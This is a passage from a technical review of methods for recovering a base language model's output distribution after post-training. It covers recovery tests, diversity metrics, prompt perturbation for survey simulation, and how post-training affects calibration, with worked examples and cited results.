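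One result from Calibration Fine-Tuning does hint at a more general change. Baldelli and colleagues measured perplexity on text from many domains, and the soft-target version lowered it or left it unchanged for 11 of the 12 models. It fell from 56.6 to 36.3 for Gemma 3 12B, but only from 9.77 to 9.54 for Qwen3-14B. Post-training tends to raise perplexity on human text, so the extra training may have reversed some of that increase. But making a model less overconfident also improves its predictions of text, as Yang's temperature corrections did, without recovering the base model's particular probabilities. The study's "Base" columns don't resolve this, because they refer to the tuned models before the extra training, not to pretrained models.

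## Tests for a recovered distribution

The evidence for the proposed methods is mostly diversity scores, benchmark scores and comparisons with human answers. None of these shows directly that a method's outputs have the base model's probabilities. More direct tests exist, and most need only an open model family and some computing time, but researchers have run few of them.

### Equal diversity, opposite preferences

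Suppose a base model chooses among five unrelated answers with the probabilities in the first row below. One recovery method produces the same answers but reverses the preferences, and another chooses each with equal probability.

| Sampler | A | B | C | D | E | Entropy (nats) | Chance that two draws differ | Effective number of answers | TV from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.42 | 0.725 | 4.12 | 0 |
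| Reversed | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.42 | 0.725 | 4.12 | 0.50 |
| Even | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.80 | 5.00 | 0.25 |

The reversed sampler matches the base model on all three measures of diversity, yet it gives the base model's rarest answer 40% of the time. The even sampler is more diverse than the base model, but it is closer to the base model's distribution than the reversed sampler is. A method can therefore keep 100% of the base model's diversity, as the reversed sampler does, without recovering its distribution.

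### What the common metrics measure

Embedding distance, the metric Zhang and colleagues used for poems, stories and jokes, is one minus the average similarity between responses. If the embeddings of the five answers had zero similarity to one another, this score would equal the chance that two draws differ. The score depends on which responses the embedding model places close together, and it doesn't use a reference distribution.

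The Vendi score, one of the metrics that Peeperkorn and colleagues used, starts from a table of similarities between all $N$ responses, with 1 for a response compared with itself. Dividing the table by $N$ and taking its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ gives

$$\text{Vendi}=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

The result ranges from 1, when all responses are identical, to $N$, when they have nothing in common, so it works as an effective number of different responses. For a large sample of the five unrelated answers, it is the exponential of the entropy, 4.12. The user can choose a similarity function based on wording or meaning, but again there is no reference.

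Recall, the share of human stories that fall close to generated ones, does use a reference. Peeperkorn and colleagues counted a human story as close to a generated one if it was no further away than the generated story's third-nearest neighbour. Recall needs many samples, and a high score means little if the human stories are alike. It also ignores how often each answer appears. All three samplers in the table would score 1 with enough draws, because each produces every answer.

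MAUVE, a metric designed for text, is closer to what recovery requires. It clusters text embeddings and uses KL divergence to compare how generated and human texts are distributed across the clusters, so it could detect reversed preferences. But Peeperkorn and colleagues point out that a low score can mean either too little variety or bad writing. Replacing the human texts with samples from the base model would make MAUVE a coarse recovery test that misses any difference within a cluster.

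Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, propose a metric called progressive conditional surprise. A base model reads several responses to the same prompt in sequence, and the metric records how unpredictable each response is, in bits per byte, given the ones before it. If the responses are alike, the later ones become easy to predict. The paper averages over random orderings and keeps the value for the last response. Gibberish never becomes predictable, so the paper multiplies this value by a coherence term, which falls when the individual responses are improbable under the base model.

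On 150 prompts, the combined score fell from 0.481 for the base OLMo 2 7B to 0.329 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after reinforcement learning. In distinguishing sets of texts that people had written to be either varied or repetitive, the score was at most 84.6% accurate, compared with 89.7% for a sentence-embedding metric. It also doesn't fully protect against gibberish. In a small synthetic test with Qwen2.5-3B as the reader, a set of scrambled responses scored 0.29, higher than the 0.19 for a coherent set.

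This metric is not a recovery test, although it uses a base model. The reader in the OLMo 2 experiment was Qwen2.5-3B, which belongs to another lineage and was not the recovery target. Using the right base model as the reader would not be enough to test recovery. In the five-answer example, the reversed sampler's first answer has an average surprise of 2.28 nats under the base model, compared with 1.42 for the base model's own answers. After reading many answers, a good reader would learn the reversed frequencies from the context, and its average surprise would approach 1.42 nats for both samplers. The coherence term would still differ, but the product does not isolate that difference.

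### Distance from the base model in the same context

The most direct test compares the recovered distribution with the base model's probabilities for what follows a fixed context, such as a plain question followed by "Answer:". The recovery method may internally use a chat template, a request for a list or any other technique, but it has to return answers to the same question. The test requires the weights of the right base model, or at least its token probabilities.

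If the method also gives token probabilities, the test can cover whole texts. Let $P$ be the base model and $Q$ the recovered distribution. The KL divergence between them over whole answers is the sum of the divergences at each token:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The average is over openings $y_{<t}$ sampled from the base model, so the measurement should use base-model text. Studies of prefilling differ on this choice. Measuring on the tuned model's own answers gives at best the divergence from tuned to base, which barely penalises the loss of continuations that the base model would produce.

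A small measured distance from the base model means little without comparisons. The recovered distribution should be closer to the base model than the tuned model is, both unmodified and at its best single temperature. It should also be closer on kinds of text not used to adjust the method.

When a method produces only text, the tester has to estimate its probabilities from frequencies, so even a perfect sampler appears to be wrong. If the base model chose evenly among the integers from 1 to 100, the frequencies in 200 draws from that distribution would have a TV distance of about 0.27 from it by chance. The excess TV that Arabi and colleagues report corrects for this. When they replaced the model's distribution with the exact target, the excess TV was 0.001, so the correction works.

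Invalid answers are another source of error. Arabi and colleagues tried the published verbalized sampling prompt on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with 100 target distributions. For 46, the model gave every outcome a probability of zero, and for 14 more it listed only impossible outcomes. A distance computed on the remaining 40 would hide most of the failure. Baldelli and colleagues found that only 9.5% of Qwen3-0.6B's answers were valid numbers before they trained it. It is safest to count invalid answers as a separate outcome for both the base model and the recovery method.

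The test also goes wrong if the target isn't the base model. The tuned Llama 3.1 8B followed Jang and colleagues' 70/30 request more closely than its base model did, so it couldn't also match the base model.

### Scoring the samples under the base model

A tester can also compute the negative log-probability of each recovered answer under the base model. The average should equal the average for the base model's own samples. This test works for methods that produce only text, and for answers too long to compare by counting how often each one appears.

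An average that is too low is as bad as one that is too high. In the five-answer example:

| Sampler | Average surprise under the base model (nats) | TV from base |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.42 | 0 |
| Always A | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| B 87% of the time, C 13% | 1.42 | 0.62 |
| Reversed | 2.28 | 0.50 |

The sampler that always answers A has the lowest surprise because A is the base model's most likely answer. A collapsed model does the same, so treating low surprise as success favours collapse over recovery. The third sampler has the same average surprise as the base model, although it never gives three of the five answers. Comparing the full range of surprise values would reveal the difference, since the base model's samples range from 0.92 to 3.00 nats and the third sampler's only from 1.39 to 1.61.

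If the method reports its probability for each answer it samples, subtracting the base model's log probability from the method's and averaging over the samples gives the KL divergence from the recovered distribution to the base. For the third sampler this is about 1.03 nats, a clear mismatch.

The result depends heavily on how the context is worded. After a bare request, a base model may give high probability to another request and low probability to any answer. Adding worked examples makes answers more likely, but the test then concerns the base model's distribution given those examples. The tester should choose one context in advance and use it for the base model's own samples too.

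### Training a classifier to tell the samples apart

Another approach is to collect answers from the base model and from the recovery method, train a classifier on part of them, and see how well it separates the rest. If the two distributions are identical, no classifier can do better than 50% on average. The best possible accuracy with equal numbers of each is

$$\frac{1+\mathrm{TV}}{2}$$

which is 75% for the reversed sampler. The test requires only samples, and it can pick up differences that nobody thought to measure.

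Classifier accuracy near 50% is convincing only if the classifier is good enough to detect a difference. It should separate the base model's answers from those of the unmodified tuned model, and fail to separate two batches from the base model. Detecting small differences takes large samples. At a total variation distance of 0.05, the best possible accuracy is 52.5%, and it takes about 1,600 held-out answers for that to be two standard errors above chance.

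High classifier accuracy can also mislead. Small differences at each token add up, so a good classifier may separate 500-word stories almost perfectly even after a method has removed most of the gap. Short answers are better for measuring progress. A classifier can also rely on trivial cues, especially length. Khoriaty and colleagues had a similar problem with length in their own metric, so they cut all responses to a prompt to the same number of bytes. They had to drop 111 of their 300 prompts because the common length was below 50 bytes.

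### Independence, rare answers and rewording

Some methods produce the right overall frequencies even though their answers depend on one another. In the five-answer example, two independent draws from the base model agree 27.5% of the time, so pairs of answers from the same list should agree about that often. This test requires only the raw lists in their original order.

Jang and colleagues ran a version of this test on ten lists of 20 outcomes that GPT-4o wrote for each target. They measured the correlation between neighbouring items, which should be near zero for independent draws. It was −0.49 for the fair coin and +0.55 for the skewed five-way target, where equal values came in runs. It was only −0.04 for the 70/30 target, even though GPT-4o wrote the items in the same order in every list, so one measure of dependence is not enough.

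A model can also easily pass the test without recovering the right distribution. Separate calls with the same prompt are independent by construction, so GPT-4o's 200 answers of "A" to the 70/30 request were independent draws, even though they came from a collapsed distribution.

Rare answers matter because post-training suppresses them most. They are usually measured by coverage, the share of valid answers that appear in a fixed number of samples. More coverage isn't always better. Someone who draws 100 times, evenly and independently, from 50 answers will find only about 87% of them on average, and an uneven base model would find fewer. A list that names all 50 is therefore too complete to be an independent sample of that size. In Zhang and colleagues' test with 40 questions, verbalized sampling over several turns raised Claude Sonnet 4's coverage from 0.05 to 0.80, but without the base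 model's coverage one can't tell whether 0.80 is too low or too high.

A better test is to group the answers by their probability in the base model and check each group's total share. In the example, D and E together should make up 15% of the recovered answers. Rare answers require many samples. Measuring a 1% share with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points takes about 1,100 draws.

The last test changes the wording or the order of the options and compares the method with the base model separately for each version. The answers don't need to stay the same, because base models are sensitive to wording too. If the base model prefers whichever option comes first, the recovered distribution should have the same preference and shift when the options are reordered. A method whose answers never change could be restating facts about the world.

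### Prompt perturbation and its checks

Jang and colleagues turned sensitivity to wording into a method, which they call Prompt-Perturbed Argyle after the political scientist whose silicon sampling procedure it modifies. Standard silicon sampling asks each simulated person the same question in the same way. The perturbed version varies three things at random in every call:

- The options appear in ascending, descending or one of two shuffled orders.
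- The question is direct, refers to a scale of 1 to 5, or is in the third person.
- The persona is in the system message, in the user's message, or in the user's message with a short recap.

Using the 36 combinations doesn't change the number of calls. On the 100 Pew questions, GPT-4o's mean TV distance from the real answers fell from 0.46 to 0.36. In a smaller test with 13 questions, shuffling the options alone gave 60% of the improvement and rephrasing alone gave 56%. Together they gave 99%, so moving the persona added almost nothing. Changes to spaces, punctuation and introductory words gave only 13%.

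The improvement closely followed the increase in entropy. Across 20 questions, each extra nat of entropy in repeated answers to the same question from the same persona was associated with a 0.27 fall in TV distance. Raising the temperature to 1.5 added much less entropy but reduced TV distance by a similar amount per nat (0.21). This is suspicious because almost any extra spread brings a collapsed sampler closer to a varied population. Jang and colleagues recognise the problem and offer three checks of whether the added variation has structure.

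The first check compares personas who lean Democratic with those who lean Republican. After perturbation, the two groups differed significantly on 33 of 50 questions, up from 27. The number of questions on which every persona gave the same answer fell from six to two. If perturbation only added noise, it should have blurred the differences between the groups. This is the best of the three checks because random answers would be unlikely to produce this result, but the increase is modest.

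They then compared the size of the party gaps with Pew's. The correlation rose from 0.573 to 0.678, and the share of gaps with the right sign rose from 64% to 76%. Only 25 questions had enough respondents from both parties, so the second change amounts to three questions, and differences this small could easily be chance.

The third check used two open models to test whether the pooled answers moved towards the distribution that the same model describes or towards an even spread. For Qwen3-8B, the distance from the described distribution fell from 0.507 to 0.291 after perturbation, while the distance from an even spread was then 0.360. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the distance from the described distribution fell from 0.556 to 0.375, while the distance from an even spread was then 0.448.

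Random noise can pass this check. For example, a model might describe its answers with the base model's row in the five-answer example, but always answer A when sampled. The distance between its samples and its description is then 0.60. If we replace half its answers with an even random choice among the five, it gives A 60% of the time and each other answer 10%. Its samples are now 0.25 from the description, closer than the 0.40 that separates them from an even spread. This looks like a move towards the description, although the added variation contains no information.

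None of the checks includes a base model. Two use human opinion, and the third uses the tuned model's own description, which may reflect ordinary knowledge about populations rather than the base distribution. Running the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the Pew questions would have shown whether perturbation brings the tuned models closer to their base versions.

The source of the variation is also unclear. A tuned model that always chose the first option would give varied answers under perturbation, but the proportions would depend on the experimenter's four orderings. The randomness would again come from outside the model, as it does when a model computes its choice from a random string. The subgroup results show that GPT-4o doesn't behave that simply, but part of the gain could come from averaging out such habits. Consistent with this, perturbation increased Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's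 distance from Pew from 0.150 to 0.222 on eight questions with two options, although eight questions are too few to settle anything. Jang and colleagues leave open why reordering changes a model's top answer.

The method helped on all four models tested with personas matched to the real respondents, including GPT-4o, whose distance fell from 0.482 to 0.394. This makes the method useful to survey researchers whatever the explanation, but the improvement is not evidence that it recovers the base model's distribution.

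### When there is no public base model

For models like GPT-4o, the tests above are impossible for outsiders, and researchers fall back on one of three substitutes.

Corpus frequencies come closest to the pretraining target, but they are available only for short, countable answers. An open corpus such as RedPajama also isn't the corpus a closed model was trained on. Frequencies are still useful for rejecting a method. If the method's answers are very far from them, as when a model outputs "California" 95% of the time, recovery is unlikely.

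Human data, by contrast, is plentiful but concerns a different target. Results can also depend on the measure. Zhang and colleagues simulated donation conversations and compared the simulated and real amounts using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Averaged over seven of the nine models they tested, the statistic fell from 0.390 with direct prompting to 0.246 with verbalized sampling. But the average error for each conversation barely changed (0.649 against 0.628), and the simulated messages became slightly harder to read, when real people's were already much easier. A version that ignored the stated probabilities and picked replies at random matched the overall distribution better (0.198), but it also let the model decide how many replies to list.

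A model's agreement with people may reflect its knowledge more than its base distribution. Huang and colleagues found that models that simulate human behaviour well also tend to describe it well, as we would expect if both abilities depend on general knowledge of people.

The third substitute is to validate a method on open lineages and assume that it works on the closed model. Only this substitute tests recovery itself, but the assumption is a weakness because closed models are larger than most open ones with a public base, and their developers train them differently. Jang and colleagues could compare base and tuned models only at 7 to 8 billion parameters, and results may depend on size, as the gains from verbalized sampling do.

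A careful validation would choose every setting, such as the temperature or the length of the list, on a few lineages and then test the method on others with the same settings. If it worked on families as different as OLMo, Llama and Qwen, at several sizes, we could reasonably expect similar results on a closed model. If each family needed its own settings, there would be no way to choose them for a model without a public base.

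### What each method has faced

The table grades the evidence for each method, not how well the method works. "Partial" means someone has compared probabilities, or a loss computed from them, with the base model of the same lineage. "Indirect" means the comparisons concern only variety, human data, corpus frequencies or targets stated in the prompt. The table omits methods that require the base model.

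| Method | Comparison with its own base model | Other evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw completion | Loss on human text, diversity, benchmark accuracy | Topics of free text | Partial; clear gaps remain |
| Prefilling | KL divergence by position, mainly on harmful answers; token ranks; diversity | None that bears on recovery | Partial; no test with natural openings inside the template |
| Temperature with fixed token bonuses | Loss on web text | None that bears on recovery | Partial; recovered at most 36% of the lost accuracy, with the base model's help in fitting |
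| Further training on ordinary text | KL divergence after the training, without the starting distance | Samples and recited passages from gpt-oss-20b | Partial; no measure of how much of the gap closed |
| Verbalized sampling | One diversity score for poems | Corpus frequencies, coverage, donations | Indirect |
| Describing a distribution | None on survey questions | Stated targets, opinion surveys | Indirect |
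| Prompt perturbation | None | Opinion surveys, the model's own descriptions | Indirect |
| Subtracting a small pair's logit change | None | Benchmark results for the forward operation | Untested |
| Steering away from the assistant | None on probabilities | Personas and style | Untested |
| Rebuilding weights from several fine-tuned versions | Near-identical images from an image generator | None that bears on recovery | Strong where it applies, but it returns the shared starting model, which may already be post-trained |

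No published study seems to have applied the classifier test to any of these methods, or checked whether rewording shifts a method's answers the way it shifts the base model's. Researchers could run all the tests on most of the prompting methods using OLMo 2 7B and a few hundred short questions, because they could then compute the base model's exact probability for every candidate answer.

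## Whether recovered probabilities are calibrated

Calibration measures how well a model's probabilities match the facts, while recovery aims to match the base model's probabilities, so accurately recovered probabilities can still be poorly calibrated. Suppose, for example, that 100 yes-or-no questions concern popular beliefs. For each question, 70% of the answers in the corpus are "yes", but "yes" is correct for only 40 of the 100.

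| Model | Probability of "yes" | TV from base | Gap between confidence in "yes" and how often it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Tuned model 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Tuned model 2 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The base model copies the corpus perfectly but is badly calibrated. Tuned model 1 is perfectly calibrated on these questions, although it is the furthest from the base. Real base models are usually well calibrated on trivia and exam questions, probably because most text that answers such questions answers them correctly.

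### Calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence, such as 0.6 to 0.7, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers $n_m$. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ in each answer and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong. Lower is better for both.

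$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\big|,\qquad \mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-o_i)^2$$

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. The table scores three ways of assigning confidence to those answers.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 for every answer | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 for every answer | 0.25 | 0.27 |
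| 0.90 for six answers, all right, and 0.30 for four answers, one right | 0.08 | 0.08 |

In the last row, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, and the Brier score is (6 × 0.01 + 0.49 + 3 × 0.09)/10. The first row has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score takes this into account, and the last row has the best Brier score.

The Brier score also works as a training target. If an answer is right with probability $p$, the expected score for confidence $c$ is $p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2$, which is lowest when $c=p$.

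### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that base GPT-4 was well calibrated and that post-training made its calibration worse. The two versions had the same average accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions, so a loss of knowledge doesn't explain the change.

Later studies of open lineages found the same pattern. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) tested seven pairs of base and tuned models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 families on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Accuracy changed little with tuning, but the ECE was 0.02 to 0.07 for the base models and 0.33 to 0.66 for the tuned ones. On the science benchmark GPQA, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% after tuning.

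Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat template. They tested base and tuned versions of six Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on MMLU, with and without the template. They measured confidence in four ways: the probability of the answer letter, the probability of the word "true" when they asked the model whether a given answer was correct, a stated percentage, and a phrase from "very low" to "very high". The table gives the ECE averaged over the six models.

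| Measure of confidence | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer letter | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.548 | 0.608 |
| Stated phrase | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 |

Leaving out the template reversed only about a sixth of the loss of calibration in the first row. Raw completion therefore restores much less of the base model's calibration than of its variety, at least on multiple-choice questions.

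The first row isn't directly comparable with the others. For the last three, the models judged all four options in turn, and three of the four are always wrong. The first row seems to cover only the chosen answers, although Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe scoring all four options. This would explain why Gemma 3 4B, which was right 58% of the time with the template, had an ECE of 0.42, the value it would have if it were completely certain of every chosen answer.

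One explanation for the overconfidence is that training rewards guessing. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so training for benchmark scores also encourages confident guesses. But *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) also finds overconfidence on MMLU after supervised fine-tuning, which has no reward to maximise. Label smoothing, which sets the training target for each demonstrated token slightly below 100%, reduced the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy.

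### Why next-token training calibrates

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why base models are calibrated. Suppose a model is 70% confident on some group of questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering the probability of its top answer on those questions would reduce the training loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce the loss. They assume that pretraining makes every such adjustment that is easy to learn.

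The adjustment is easy to learn only if the network can work out, before it writes the first token, how likely each answer is. This is plausible for "What is the capital of France?" but not for a mathematics problem that the model has to solve step by step. The theory therefore predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly, but makes no such prediction for models trained by reinforcement learning or for answers that follow a chain of reasoning.

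Researchers tested calibration on more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each question, they drew 50 answers and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted together. They took the largest group's share of the 50 answers as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. Many tuned models were overconfident.

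Base models that reasoned before answering mathematics problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a small share of the samples. Even a perfect copy of a base model would therefore give poorly calibrated frequencies on such problems.

In one lineage built on Mistral 7B, the DPO version was badly miscalibrated, while the version with only supervised fine-tuning stayed closer to the base model. The theory allows for this because supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining. The result for supervised fine-tuning seems to conflict with the overconfidence other researchers found after it. The findings may differ because one study measured confidence with sampled answers to open questions and the other with multiple-choice questions.

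### Mixing in the base weights

Hu and colleagues recovered part of the lost calibration by interpolating between the base and tuned weights. With Llama 3.1 8B, a mixture that was 70% tuned had an ECE of 0.065 on GPQA, compared with 0.320 for the tuned model. It was also more accurate (33.0%) than the tuned model (29.1%) or the base model (31.5%). *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the base model to correct the tuned model's confidence without changing its parameters.

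These methods need the base model, but they help separate the goals. On SimBench, which tests how well models predict the distribution of people's responses, the base model scored 7.7, the tuned model 18.2 and the best mixture 20.4. The base model is the best calibrated about facts but was the worst at predicting human responses, so a method that restored it exactly would lower the SimBench score. The best mixtures also gave more varied answers than the tuned model, but according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), no one had studied how variety in a model's wording relates to its stated confidence or calibration.

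### Token probabilities, frequencies and stated numbers

There are three ways to get a probability from a tuned model. The first is to read the token probabilities, which suits answers that are one token long, such as a letter in a multiple-choice test. The second is to sample repeatedly and count how often each answer appears. This also works for longer answers, and for one-token answers the frequencies approach the token probabilities as the number of samples grows. The third is to have the model write a probability as text, which may not match the other two.

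Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the method of asking a model whether a proposed answer is true and reading the probability of "True". They worked mainly with base models. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, studied RLHF models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose interfaces often gave no token probabilities. They estimated confidence from how often the most common answer appeared in ten samples, and compared this with the confidence the model stated, either for a single guess or for the best of four guesses. TriviaQA covers trivia, SciQ covers science, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. The figures are ECEs.

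| Model and measure of confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4, one stated guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| GPT-4, four stated guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, ten samples | 0.151 | 0.266 | 0.405 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, one stated guess | 0.071 | 0.196 | 0.386 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, four stated guesses | 0.069 | 0.105 | 0.231 |

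The stated probabilities were better calibrated than the sample-based ones in every case, mainly because their scale was better. They weren't much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Tian and colleagues calculated Brier scores after fitting the best single temperature to each method. For GPT-4, sampling scored 0.077 on TriviaQA and 0.186 on SciQ, while four stated guesses scored 0.081 and 0.185. The stated guesses were clearly better only on TruthfulQA, where they lowered the score from 0.362 to 0.245.

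Stated confidence did much worse in the experiments by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. When their tuned models judged every option, the ECE for stated percentages was about twice that for the probability of "true". Only one option in four is right, so a model that stated 85% for every option would have an ECE of 0.60, close to the tuned models' average. Part of the problem is that models rate the same answer more highly in the assistant's turn than in the user's turn. The difference averaged 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the confidence measure, and the effect also appeared in GPT-5.2.

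Moving the answer to the user's turn improved calibration, in some cases beyond the base model's. But this only changes who appears to have given the answer, so the improvement is not evidence that the method recovers the base distribution.

### Distributions over candidate answers

Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, asked models to list all plausible answers with probabilities that add up to 1. For open questions, the list included "None of the above" to cover answers the model didn't name. They wanted an accurate confidence in the top answer, whereas verbalized sampling uses a similar prompt to get varied outputs. The table compares the expected calibration error (ECE) of their method with the ECE from asking for one stated confidence and from asking for two guesses with probabilities.

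| Questions and method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, one confidence | 0.425 | 0.313 | 0.263 | 0.241 |
| Multiple choice, two guesses | 0.393 | 0.302 | 0.178 | 0.195 |
| Multiple choice, full distribution | 0.202 | 0.171 | 0.136 | 0.143 |
| Open, one confidence | 0.630 | 0.519 | 0.277 | 0.285 |
| Open, two guesses | 0.570 | 0.477 | 0.186 | 0.242 |
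| Open, full distribution | 0.331 | 0.274 | 0.100 | 0.094 |

Accuracy stayed about the same, so the distribution improved only the confidence. Much of the gain comes from requiring the probabilities to add up to 1, which stops a model from giving 90% to one answer and 60% to another. Without that requirement, the multiple-choice ECE for Qwen3-4B rose from 0.202 to 0.391. When a program rescaled the unconstrained numbers, the ECE fell to 0.145, below the 0.202 from the model's own normalized probabilities, but the rescaled numbers were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Simple arithmetic can therefore improve calibration a lot without access to the base model's probabilities.

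The method doesn't always help. Jhang notes that for Qwen3-4B on OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, both ECE and Brier score were worse with a distribution than with a single confidence score.

Jhang's experiments show that stated probabilities depend on the form of the request. In all 15 model configurations, a new sentence of evidence moved the stated probability in the right direction, by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points. When he introduced the evidence with "Someone said that" instead of presenting it as something the model had learned, the movement was 2 to 9 points smaller in 13 of the 15. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduced the share of extreme answers in every configuration, but usually also made the probabilities move less.

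These results don't measure calibration. The annotations give the direction in which each probability should move but not how far, so less extreme answers could be better or worse calibrated.

### Probabilities in a shared task

*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's probabilities are useful to another model. Two copies of a model each saw half the cells of a small maze and took turns sending messages about the next move. Each message contained a single move, the model's stated probabilities for the possible moves, or how often each move appeared in ten sampled responses.

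Sampled frequencies led to more solved mazes than stated probabilities for GPT-4.1-mini, while the two did about equally well for GPT-5.4-nano. When the ten samples did not all agree, GPT-5.4-nano's frequencies were highly overconfident, and its stated probabilities were comparatively well calibrated. Shi and colleagues suggest that more capable models state uncertainty better, while heavier post-training makes a model's samples agree too often. Both ideas are plausible, but the comparison covers only 30 mazes and two models whose training differs in many undisclosed ways.

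Shi and colleagues also trained a small network on 100 other mazes to correct the stated probabilities. After four rounds of messages, the correction at least doubled the success rate for all four models they tested. But the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a simple rule that replaced any preference for up or left with equal chances of down and right did about as well as the trained network, so the network had mostly learned this pattern in the mazes.

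### Recovered or learned

In the MMLU experiments, the percentages that base models stated had an average ECE of 0.393, compared with 0.096 for the probability they assigned to "true". This suggests that stated confidence in tuned models is not the base model's calibration coming back. If it were, base models should state well-calibrated numbers too. A reader of the forum post *are language models good at making predictions* gave a reason to expect their poor calibration, arguing that a base model predicts a written number as it does any other text, so the number should follow the habits of people who write down probabilities. By this argument, if people round to the nearest 10%, a base model will too.

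Ordinary post-training doesn't reliably teach the skill either, since stated percentages were worse in the tuned versions of all six models. Training that rewards calibration does teach it. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the confidence. For Qwen3-4B on open questions, this lowered the ECE from 0.630 to 0.254 for a single stated confidence and from 0.331 to 0.093 for a full distribution. They also trained Qwen3-8B from its base version, without assistant training first, and reached an ECE of 0.078 with the distribution method.

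A model that is always certain has an expected calibration error (ECE) equal to its error rate, so its ECE falls as it gets more answers right, even though its confidence never changes. This weakens the evidence that calibration improves with capability. GPT-4.1 was wrong on 28% of multiple-choice questions and its single stated confidences had an ECE of 0.263, so it was close to certain throughout. The same effect may explain a comparison in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023). Of the medical exam answers to which each model gave a probability of about 0.96, GPT-4 got 93% right and GPT-3.5 got 55% right.

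So better stated calibration is most likely a learned skill. It must draw on knowledge from pretraining. A small update to a base model can often teach it to predict its own distribution of answers, as Nakkiran and colleagues found with Qwen2.5. But the reward in calibration training depends on whether answers are right, not on what the base model would have written. On the popular beliefs in the first example, it would push the probability of "yes" towards 0.40, away from the base model's 0.70.
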